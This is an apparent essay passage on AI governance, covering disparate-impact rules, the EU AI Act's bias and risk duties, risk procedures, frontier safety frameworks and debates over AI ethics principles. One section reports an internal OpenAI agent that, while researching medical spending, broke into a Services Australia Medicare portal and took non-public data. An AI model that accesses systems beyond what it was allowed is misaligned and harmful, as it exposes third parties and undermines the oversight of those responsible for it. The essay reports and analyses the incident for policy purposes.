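In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, are unconstitutional. The department argued that employers who fear liability for unequal outcomes will hire by race to avoid them.

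This incentive is real, especially for a small employer that can't afford a study to justify its test. But the guidelines don't make a disparity illegal by itself. They exist largely to explain how an employer can show that a test with an adverse impact is job-related. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, thinks the essential question about any screening device is whether it is job-related. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that existing civil rights law is one of the few tools for holding employers to account when automated systems reject qualified people.

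The opinion leaves the statute in place, and private and state-law claims remain possible (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). The EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

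Employers now have less reason to test for bias. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) notes that the DOJ opinion complicates their decision on whether to keep testing. Testing creates a record that a private claimant could use, and a company that doesn't test is now less likely to hear from a federal agency. This is bad for applicants, who can rarely discover a disparity on their own.

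#### Data and bias under the EU AI Act

The EU regulates the data as well as the outcome. Under the current text of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Amsterdam would have had trouble defending its training data under these rules, because most of the people in it merited investigation.

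Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not name a fairness metric or say how large a gap between groups is acceptable. A provider could equalise either precision or error rates across groups and present that as an appropriate measure. Because the article refers to illegal discrimination, the question falls under equality law, where EU judges decide case by case without a fixed threshold such as the four-fifths rule.

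Checking for bias often requires data that privacy law restricts. A company needs to know people's ethnicity to compare error rates by ethnicity, but the GDPR generally forbids processing such data, along with data on health, religion and sexual orientation. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the exception to a new Article 4a of the Act and extended it to organisations that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI.

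An organisation may process the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the purpose. It must limit access and re-use, record why it needed the data, not pass them to anyone else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias, if not sooner. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to allow such processing only where strictly necessary, and the final agreement restored that standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

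Article 4a permits the newly included organisations to use sensitive data to find bias, but explicitly doesn't require them to look for it. Article 10 does require this of providers of high-risk systems, but the same amendments postponed that duty. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Before December 2027, a provider may use sensitive data to find bias in its hiring software, but the AI Act doesn't require it to check for bias.

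### Whether context can settle the choice

Some people reply that the conflict is less serious than it looks, because how a system is used usually shows which measure matters. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and university admissions, where society may want groups to have equal chances, but hard to justify for predicting crime. The consequences of being flagged also matter. When a flag leads to an offer of free cancer screening, avoiding false negatives should come first, because a wrong flag results in an unnecessary scan, while a missed case may result in a death. False positives deserve more weight if the flag triggers a fraud investigation.

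This reply is right about many cases, and it rules out the conclusion that all measures are equally good. It works less well when people have different stakes in the same decision. An innocent defendant wants to know how likely the tool is to flag someone who won't reoffend, which is the false positive rate. A judge looking at a flagged defendant wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. Kleinberg and colleagues give a good reason to take the judge's interest seriously. If the same score means different things in different groups, the judge has an incentive to treat people with that score differently by group. But this reason doesn't address the innocent defendant's interest, and knowing more about the courtroom won't show whose interest should prevail.

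Somebody therefore has to choose between the measures. A usable fairness rule would state the chosen measure, the groups to compare, the largest acceptable gap and who may change any of these. Amsterdam had settled most of these points and published its reasons, so outsiders could dispute them.

An organisation can also make the choice between fairness measures matter less. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that optimising a model afterwards is no substitute for addressing the deeper causes of discrimination, and that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. Many mistakes on a benefit form are honest ones, which a clearer form would prevent. And if a flag led only to a letter asking for a missing document, a wrongly flagged applicant would spend a few minutes replying instead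 of having a home visit.

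## Risk mitigation: from a general duty to a working procedure

Replacing a home visit with a letter is a simple case of risk mitigation because it makes a wrong flag less harmful, even though the model is no more accurate. AI principles state the duty to mitigate risk in a sentence or two, but the working procedure comes from laws, technical standards and industries that managed dangerous products long before AI.

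### What the OECD principles ask for

Principle 1.4 of the OECD Recommendation rules out only "unreasonable" safety or security risks. The word implies that some risk is reasonable, but the text doesn't specify how much. The principle also calls for the ability to override or retire a harmful system, which takes preparation. For example, a welfare agency that has dismissed all the staff who decided applications by hand can't switch off its software without also stopping payments.

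Since the 2024 revision, the duty to manage risk systematically has been part of the accountability principle, in 1.5(c). Under the OECD text, how much each actor should do depends on its role, the context and its "ability to act". For example, a firm that rents access to someone else's language model can't retrain it, but can restrict what its own product does with the model's answers. Under the same text, AI actors should also co-operate with suppliers and users where appropriate, which makes sense because one company may be best placed to reduce a risk that another created. Neither principle lists steps or specifies who may accept the remaining risk.

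### The procedure step by step

Suppose a welfare agency wants software to decide 200,000 applications a year for help with heating bills. The agency first sets the scope by writing down what the software will decide, whom it will affect and which parts of the service the assessment covers. If it assesses only the software, it will miss problems elsewhere in the service, such as an appeals line that nobody answers.

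It then lists the hazards, or possible sources of harm. The software might refuse people who qualify, leak medical details or crash in January. Past complaints, interviews with applicants and reports of failures elsewhere help identify these hazards. Nobody will estimate or reduce a risk that isn't on the list.

The agency next estimates likelihood and severity. It runs the software on old applications that experienced staff have carefully decided again, and finds that it wrongly refuses 0.5% of them. At 200,000 decisions a year, that would harm 1,000 people, assuming each person applies once. Most will wait six weeks for a successful appeal, but suppose 20 have a lung disease that a cold home could make much worse.

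The agency could avoid the risk by letting the software approve applications but never refuse them. Or it could reduce the risk by having staff check some of the refusals. Suppose the software would refuse 60,000 applications a year, and staff check the 10,000 refusals with the lowest confidence scores. If they catch half of all wrongful refusals, the rate falls to 0.25%, which leaves 500 people wrongly refused. Those 500 could include all 20 of those with lung disease, so the agency might also send every application that mentions a serious illness to a person. Insurance is another common way to treat a risk, but it would compensate the agency rather than the applicants.

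The agency then tests whether the safeguard works, ideally against a pass mark it set beforehand. Small tests can mislead when errors are rare. In 1,000 test cases, a system with the original 0.5% rate would produce five wrongful refusals on average, and one with the improved rate would produce 2.5. But the original system would produce two or fewer by chance about one time in eight. With 20,000 cases, the averages are 100 and 50, and the test will almost always distinguish the two rates.

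If someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk does so, the agency starts using the software and monitors it. Wrongful refusals are hard to detect because many people never appeal. If only one in five wrongly refused people appeals, 100 successful appeals a year suggest 500 wrongful refusals. Staff can get a better estimate by taking a random sample of refusals and deciding those cases again. The agency also needs to decide in advance what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom and how quickly.

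### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Many organisations replace numerical estimates with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose the agency uses a matrix in which likelihood is low if a fault affects fewer than 100 people a year and medium if it affects 100 to 1,000. Severity is serious if people go without heating for more than ten days. One fault leaves 90 people without heating for 100 days each, or 9,000 days in total. A second leaves 110 people without heating for 11 days each, or 1,210 days. Both are serious, but only the second reaches medium likelihood, so it gets the higher rating although it causes about a seventh of the harm.

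Cox found that risk matrices do worst when frequent harms are mild and rare ones are severe. In such cases they can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many AI risks fit this pattern. A chatbot, for example, may make trivial mistakes every day and, very rarely, contribute to a death. Cox recommended using matrices cautiously, and they can still help people separate trivial risks from grave ones at a first meeting. But an agency that already knows its error rate is 0.5% gains nothing by rating it "low".

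### Who may accept the remaining risk

The arithmetic doesn't show whether 500 wrongful refusals a year are acceptable, but comparisons help a little. The software is a clear improvement if staff deciding by hand wrongly refused 2,000 people a year, but it is worse if they wrongly refused 100. Checking the other 50,000 refusals at ten minutes each would take about 8,300 hours, the work of roughly five full-time staff. The agency still has to make a value judgement, but a much clearer one, about whether five salaries are too much to pay to spare up to 500 people six weeks in the cold.

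Who should make the judgement is harder to settle. The supplier wants the sale and the agency's managers save on wages, but neither risks going without heating. The applicants bear that risk, but 200,000 people can't each negotiate with the agency. For a public benefit, a minister who answers to parliament has a better claim to accept the risk than a project manager. At the least, the record should name the person who accepted the risk, give the reasons and set a date to reconsider the decision.

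It also helps if people who did not build the model, and have nothing to gain from it, can review it and object. Banks call this independent challenge. It is one component of the framework that the OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, wrote for examiners who assess banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions.

### Standards and laws compared

The best-known American procedure is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It has four functions. "Map" covers scope and hazards, "measure" covers estimates and tests, and "manage" covers treatment, monitoring and response. "Govern" assigns responsibility and applies throughout the other three. Each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk.

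NIST has since added to the framework, publishing a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another on critical infrastructure in April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) page. It is also revising the main text. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. By contrast, the OECD had added wording on misinformation and environmental sustainability a year earlier to a Recommendation that the United States supports. American companies can still assess these risks, but a busy team is likely to miss a hazard that is no longer on the standard checklist. The White House did not mention the framework's language on managing "harmful biases", so that part may survive.

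The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published two relevant standards in 2023. The online guide *Risk management* describes ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI on managing AI risks. It builds on ISO 31000, a standard for managing any kind of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. The certificate covers the management system, not the safety of a particular product. Two welfare agencies could both be certified even if one tolerates 500 wrongful refusals a year and the other 5,000.

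Article 9 of the EU AI Act makes a similar procedure compulsory for providers of high-risk systems, which would include the heating software because a public authority would use it to decide who gets an essential benefit. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page adds several things that the voluntary frameworks leave open:

- Providers must treat risks in a fixed order. They first eliminate or reduce them through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what they can't eliminate, and also inform and, where appropriate, train the deployer. A warning in the manual is therefore no substitute for a feasible redesign.
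- They must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, so a supplier can't look at the results and then choose a pass mark.
- Both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must be acceptable. Fifty small risks could each pass and still add up to too much.
- They must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

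The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The unanswered appeals line would fall outside it, so the agency would have to address that risk in its own rights assessment. Article 9 also does not define "acceptable" or specify who judges it. In practice the provider judges first, and a regulator may disagree later. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* calls for further guidance to keep the Act's safeguards effective as the technology changes. A supplier would need such guidance to decide whether 500 wrongful refusals are acceptable.

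Article 9 relies heavily on a system's intended purpose, which is little help with a general-purpose model that can write poems, computer code or phishing emails. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets out a different procedure for models that could cause harm on a very large scale. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter matters only to the "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

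Signatories must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They develop scenarios for how each harm could happen and write down in advance what would make the risk acceptable. They also estimate when their models might exceed the highest risk tier they have already reached, as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* notes. Possible safeguards include filtering dangerous material out of training data and releasing a model to a few users first. A summary by the law firm BCLP, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that companies repeat the assessment at least every 12 months and send the EU's AI Office a report before they put a model on the market.

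| Text | Legal force | Who uses it | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Any organisation | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary guidance | Any organisation | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with optional certification | Any organisation | The organisation; an auditor checks the process |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Binding, from December 2027 at the earliest | Providers of high-risk systems | The provider; a regulator can disagree |
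| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Providers of the most advanced models | The provider, by criteria the AI Office can read |

In every row, an organisation that benefits from the system makes the first decision about its remaining risk. The texts differ mainly in whether anyone outside that organisation can examine and overrule the decision.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

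The welfare agency could estimate its error rate because it had thousands of old applications. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have no such record of the worst harms their products might cause. Suppose a model could help someone start an epidemic that kills 10,000 people, and experts put the yearly chance anywhere between one in a hundred and one in a million. Multiplying likelihood by severity then gives between 100 and 0.01 expected deaths a year, a range so wide that it is almost useless to the developer.

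Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, distinguish such uncertainty from ordinary risk. They recommend a guide under which governments would rely less on predictions and more on resilience, by reducing weak points, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to change course. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is safer from a cyberattack whether its chance of suffering one is 1% or 20%. This is good advice, but it shifts part of the burden of AI from developers to everyone who has to prepare for it.

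Developers have mostly turned to capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do rather than how likely a disaster is. For example, a company might decide that a model needs much stronger safeguards if it can break into well-defended computer networks without help. The company tests each new model for that ability. If the model falls well short, the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. Otherwise, it restricts access or delays release until the stronger safeguards are ready. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called for companies to make such "if-then commitments" and for governments to put more of the burden of proving safety on developers.

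A document that sets out a company's thresholds and the matching safeguards is usually called a frontier safety framework. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic had not shown that the model could do this, so a rule that required proof of danger would have allowed its release with weaker safeguards.

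Setting a threshold still requires a judgement about risk, and thresholds also depend on good tests. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, reports that current evaluations often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world, partly because test conditions differ from real ones and partly because some scores are inflated. For a dangerous ability, a score that is too low is more worrying than an inflated one, which would only make a developer too careful. This is why the EU code calls for a safety margin.

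Outside testing also guards against a company's commercial incentive to pass its own model. Under the EU code, independent evaluators should test a model in addition to the company's own testing, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is practical because few organisations can do this work, but it may leave the least-understood models without an outside test.

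### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia in 2026 tested several of these steps. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data.

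OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days after that. It sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

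The direct harm appears to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better.

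The most important detail for risk procedures is that the agent was internal. A safety report due before a model goes on the market does little about a model already running inside the company with its safeguards removed. The agent was also doing a harmless task, looking up health spending, when it broke into a computer. Tests for dangerous capabilities usually measure whether a model can do this when told to, and a hazard list that covered only malicious users would have missed this case.

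A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. Under the EU code, which OpenAI has signed, a company should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The code provides for reports to European authorities, not Australian ones, and this breach might not have counted as serious. But a similar rule in Australia could have brought the email forward from 10 September to 17 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because the five days start only when the company learns of its model's involvement, so better monitoring would have helped more.

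Australia plans to require AI companies to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents and to allow independent checks of their models, with significant penalties for those that don't, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Governments will also need a better way to receive these notifications than a public inbox. In the United States, where the government now calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident reporting between organisations and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

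### Whether risk management trades away rights

Some human rights advocates object to applying this procedure to rights at all. A person who qualifies for a heating payment is entitled to it, and quicker decisions for 199,500 other people don't make it lawful to refuse her. Article 9 gives the objection some force because it treats fundamental rights, like health and safety, as something a system can put at risk, and then requires a judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

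Defenders of risk management reply that it can include prohibitions. The AI Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and a provider can't avoid a ban by showing large benefits. Article 9 applies only to systems that the bans don't cover. Before estimating any probabilities, the welfare agency could likewise decide that its software may never refuse anyone, or may never use nationality as an input.

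This reply works for acts that an organisation can identify in advance and avoid, such as using nationality, but not for wrongful refusals. Human clerks make them too, and the only way to guarantee that there are none is to approve everybody or close the scheme. It is better for the agency to estimate openly how many there will be than to pretend there will be none.

The advocates are still right that accepting a risk doesn't cancel anyone's rights. A minister who accepts 500 wrongful refusals allows the agency to run the software, but each of those 500 people is still entitled to the payment. Since the agency expects these errors, it should also pay for staff to find the people affected.

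## Whether principles can guide decisions

A minister can't learn from the OECD Recommendation whether 500 wrongful refusals a year are too many. Some critics think AI principles only need more detail, which standards and procedures can supply. Others think the principles can't guide decisions at all, and that companies publish them mainly to look responsible.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

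Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, noted that AI principles closely resemble the four principles of medical ethics. Many people found this resemblance reassuring, since doctors have used those four principles for decades. Mittelstadt argued that the principles work in medicine because of four conditions that AI development lacked.

Doctors and patients broadly share an aim, and doctors have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to put the patient's interests first. AI companies, by contrast, owe their main duties to shareholders, and the people their systems score are often not their customers.

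Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code dates from 1847, and later scandals led to more specific duties. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared account of what a good developer does.

Third, medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees, accreditation and a body of decided cases. Clinicians follow hospital policies that already take principles such as "justice" and "autonomy" into account, and rarely reason directly from the principles themselves.

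The fourth condition is accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose the licence to practise, while a software engineer expelled from a professional association can keep working.

Mittelstadt warned against treating a compromise on wording as a consensus on what to do, because agreement on a principle does not extend to the norms and requirements derived from it. Suppose everyone agrees that AI should be fair. A developer derives from this the norm that error rates should be equal across groups, and from that norm a requirement that the gap stay below two percentage points. Someone can accept fairness and reject equal error rates for good reasons, so the norm and the requirement each need their own justification.

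He proposed, among other things, licensing the developers of high-risk systems, studying real cases inside companies, and examining business models as well as the conduct of individual engineers.

The comparison makes medicine look a little better than it is, as Mittelstadt partly admits. In the Tuskegee study, American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, until 1972, even though the doctors belonged to an old profession with a common aim. In response, Congress passed a law in 1974 that created the commission that wrote the Belmont Report, the source of much of today's research ethics. Aircraft manufacturers also owe their main duties to shareholders, but they can't sell an airliner without a regulator's certificate. Legal accountability may therefore matter more than the other three conditions.

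### The four conditions in 2026

AI developers still have no common aim with the people they affect. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and OpenAI became one in October 2025. Directors of such companies must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this requirement, and directors owe no duty to members of the public. Six of the 15 professionals whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed described a conflict between fairness and profitability.

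The field has gained more history since 2019, including public failures such as SyRI and Amsterdam's Smart Check, but it hasn't become a profession. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) found that practitioners' personal values directly influenced their decisions on ethics and accountability. Mittelstadt thought it unacceptable for the public to depend on such values, because an employee who puts the public first may suffer serious personal consequences.

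Many methods are now available. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) analysed the 938 entries in the OECD's catalogue of tools as of July 2025. Most served transparency, fairness or robustness, and very few dealt with environmental impact. The catalogue included 24 trust marks, which certify that a system or organisation meets certain criteria. These mostly covered testing and operation, and rarely covered design or data collection, when changes are easier to make. The count doesn't show whether the tools work. Amsterdam used several kinds of assessment and still shelved its system.

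Some developers now write principles into instructions for AI. Coding agents, which write and change software largely by themselves, read configuration files that describe how they should behave in a project. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) used two language models to search 40,079 such files from 8,893 open-source projects for statements matching Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles. They found such statements in 39.4% of files and 61.5% of projects. Checks against human readers suggest that about 85% of the files the models picked out were relevant, and that the models found about 89% of all relevant files.

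The statements were concrete. Accountability usually became a rule that the agent must get a person's approval, and transparency became an instruction to explain its work and report it honestly. Developers can therefore turn principles into instructions, but they changed the content in doing so. Fairness mostly became accessibility and translation into other languages, and the files mainly protected developers and maintainers rather than the public. Some of the rules may be good engineering that happens to match a principle. Gao and colleagues also did not test whether the agents obey the rules.

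Accountability has changed the most. In 2019 Mittelstadt thought stronger legal mechanisms were unlikely in the near term, but the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, although its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Seven of McCormack and colleagues' interviewees thought that fines and orders to stop were at least somewhat helpful, while five worried that fines were too low or ineffective. Two reported financial pressure on auditors to approve what they were auditing. The new penalties fall on companies. Engineers generally don't need a licence to build AI, so regulators can't punish them by revoking one.

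### When principles conflict

Principles in the same set can support conflicting decisions, even when they are well enforced. The OECD calls its five principles complementary and wants them "considered as a whole", but it doesn't rank them. Most other sets of principles have no ranking either.

In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) propose that AI ethics focus mainly on conflicts between principles, which they call tensions. They give the example of a British parliamentary committee that wanted no AI system to have a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Some systems diagnose disease more accurately than doctors but can't fully explain their decisions, and a patient might sensibly prefer the more accurate diagnosis.

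In a strict trade-off, more of one value always means less of another, so somebody has to choose between them. Practical tensions exist only because of current technology or institutions. Research may remove these, but a hospital that wants to use a system today still has to choose or wait.

#### Testing for bias without asking everyone's ethnicity

Suppose an employer gets 20,000 applications a year and uses AI to decide whom to interview. To check for ethnic bias, the employer needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which many would rather keep private.

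Part of the conflict is only practical, because the employer can start with a name-swap test on invented CVs, which uses no data from real applicants. But this test misses neutral-looking criteria that mostly exclude one group, so the employer also has to compare real outcomes.

The employer doesn't need to know everyone's ethnicity, though. Say 10% of applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and the AI selects 40% of the others for interview. The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen applicants must answer a question about ethnicity to give the employer an 80% chance of detecting a given gap, using the usual 5% significance level.

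| Minority applicants interviewed | Gap | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 points | 1,900 |
| 32% | 8 points | 3,000 |
| 35% | 5 points | 8,000 |
| 38% | 2 points | 51,000 |

A strict trade-off remains, because finding smaller gaps means asking more people. The employer could settle it by using the American four-fifths rule, under which selection rates of 32% and 40% are borderline. It would then collect 3,000 answers, keep them away from the recruiters and delete them after the test. If many people decline to answer, it would have to ask more people, and those who do answer may not be typical.

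The employer needed both principles to see the problem. It might have questioned all 20,000 applicants if it had considered only fairness, or none if it had considered only privacy. But neither principle determines the number 3,000, which depends on a threshold from a regulator's guideline. A minority applicant could fairly object that a four-point gap matters too and that this test will probably miss it.

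Other conflicts are harder to reduce. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets any researcher inspect the model, but the developer can't take the weights back if someone removes the safeguards. Sharing them only with a few vetted researchers is more secure but less open. Privacy can also conflict with safety after a system is released. The practitioners in the 2025 study of software engineering named privacy rules as an obstacle to monitoring systems in use.

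Whittlestone and colleagues want extensive public engagement on such choices, because cost-benefit figures often contain hidden value judgements. Researchers can also measure which trade-offs people would accept. For *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia and 205 in China imagined a medical, financial or educational setting and chose between AI systems with different traits. Forced choices reveal priorities better than asking people whether they value privacy, since nearly everyone does. But knowing what most people prioritise can't settle what an employer owes to a minority.

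### An experiment with a code of ethics

If principles guide decisions, people who have just read some should decide differently from people who haven't. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. Their participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

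Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of its culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. They all then responded to 11 short scenarios about topics such as collecting user data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. Each scenario offered two possible actions and an "unsure" option.

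The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among professionals who saw the code, 21 of 49 (43%) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of 56 (38%) in the other group.

Hagendorff's conclusion from the experiment, that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero", goes too far. With groups this small, a code that raised the share of professionals giving a particular answer from 50% to 60% would have produced a statistically significant result only about one time in six. The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the code added to a general appeal to ethics. Participants said what they would do after a few minutes' reading, and none faced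 a sanction. The code also covers computing as a whole, so the result applies to AI principles only by analogy.

Other research is mixed. McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies, mostly of business decisions, that found fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) that may explain the difference. It found that merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour, but codes did have one when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

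One result in the experiment did reach statistical significance. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not assign knowledge of the scandal at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, the result fits Mittelstadt's view that developers need real cases as well as principles.

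### The charges of uselessness and ethics washing

Munn (2022) draws a harsher conclusion in *The uselessness of AI ethics*. He calls AI principles meaningless because a company can define a word like "beneficence" to suit a product it has already planned. He calls them isolated because ethics is not taken seriously in either the technology industry or computer science degrees, and toothless because nobody is penalized for breaking them. For example, the council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI projects would have had no power to veto any of them.

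Munn also calls principles dangerous because they divert money and expertise from better work. He doesn't estimate how much, and the people who write principles may not otherwise be auditing models. His alternatives are to address wider injustice and to do narrower technical work, such as documenting datasets and auditing systems. But in one of the audit methods he recommends, developers check their work against their organisation's principles, which would be pointless if principles were useless. His better argument is that accountability must be backed by lawsuits, fines or bans.

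The charge of ethics washing is about motive. Papademas and colleagues (2025) use the term for a misleading and superficial commitment to ethics without substantive action. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, Wagner made the related charge that companies turn to ethics to avoid binding rules.

The best-known accusation came from Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of the 52 members of the European Commission's expert group. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the task of defining non-negotiable limits on the use of AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by governments, but the final guidelines set no such limits. In slides for a European Parliament (2019) panel that March, Metzinger called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated".

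Metzinger made the complaint public in an April 2019 op-ed, *Ethics washing made in Europe*. He also thought the phrase "trustworthy AI" was nonsense, since only people can be trustworthy. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on some passages, expressed the same disappointment and quoted his charge that industry uses ethical debates to buy time.

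Metzinger's account is good evidence of how the limits disappeared, though he had lost the argument and was hardly neutral. His overall verdict was milder than his headline. In the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines a compromise of which he was "not proud", but also the best text in the world on the subject. Even if industry was trying to delay regulation, it did not avoid it altogether. The AI Act later banned certain kinds of social scoring, one of the uses on his list, although it doesn't cover military systems.

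### The case for principles

Defenders of principles can accept most of this. The AI governance researcher Elizabeth Seger, in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, distinguishes two ways principles might be used. Developers might derive specific rules from them, and Seger agrees that this runs into the problems critics describe. Principles might also influence the culture of a profession, so that its members expect certain behaviour of one another and are readier to accept binding rules. Seger therefore sees principles as supplementing law rather than replacing it.

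An engineer who thinks a dataset is unfair to disabled people could raise the matter more safely if her company has publicly endorsed fairness, because she would be holding the company to its word. Her manager would find it harder to dismiss the question as irrelevant, though the principle would not determine what the manager should do.

Principles also help people interpret rules. Suppose a rule forbids a welfare agency from using nationality as an input, and its supplier uses the language of the application form instead. The supplier has followed the wording of the rule, but an official who knows that the rule exists to prevent unfair treatment can see the problem and ask for the language field to be removed too.

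Principles can also make laws easier to write. Legislators who start from an agreed vocabulary have fewer definitions to argue about, and the drafters of the AI Act took their definition of an AI system from the OECD. Medicine provides some evidence for this, since American regulators drew on the Belmont Report when they rewrote the rules on research with human subjects. But Congress had created the commission that wrote the report, so principles and law developed together.

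A further defence is that guidelines are still young and their authors can correct the faults that Munn describes. Better drafting can certainly correct vagueness, as the coding files show, but it can't attach sanctions to a set of principles.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two sides disagree more about the effects of principles than about their wording, and researchers can test those effects. The easiest way is with coding agents. Researchers could give the same agent the same tasks with no ethical instructions, with a general one such as "be transparent", and with a specific one such as "list every test you skipped". If only the specific instruction changes what the agent does, the critics are right that principles don't guide action until somebody turns them into specific instructions. Gao and colleagues suggest building benchmarks for this purpose. However, the results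 would not apply to the managers who decide which products to build.

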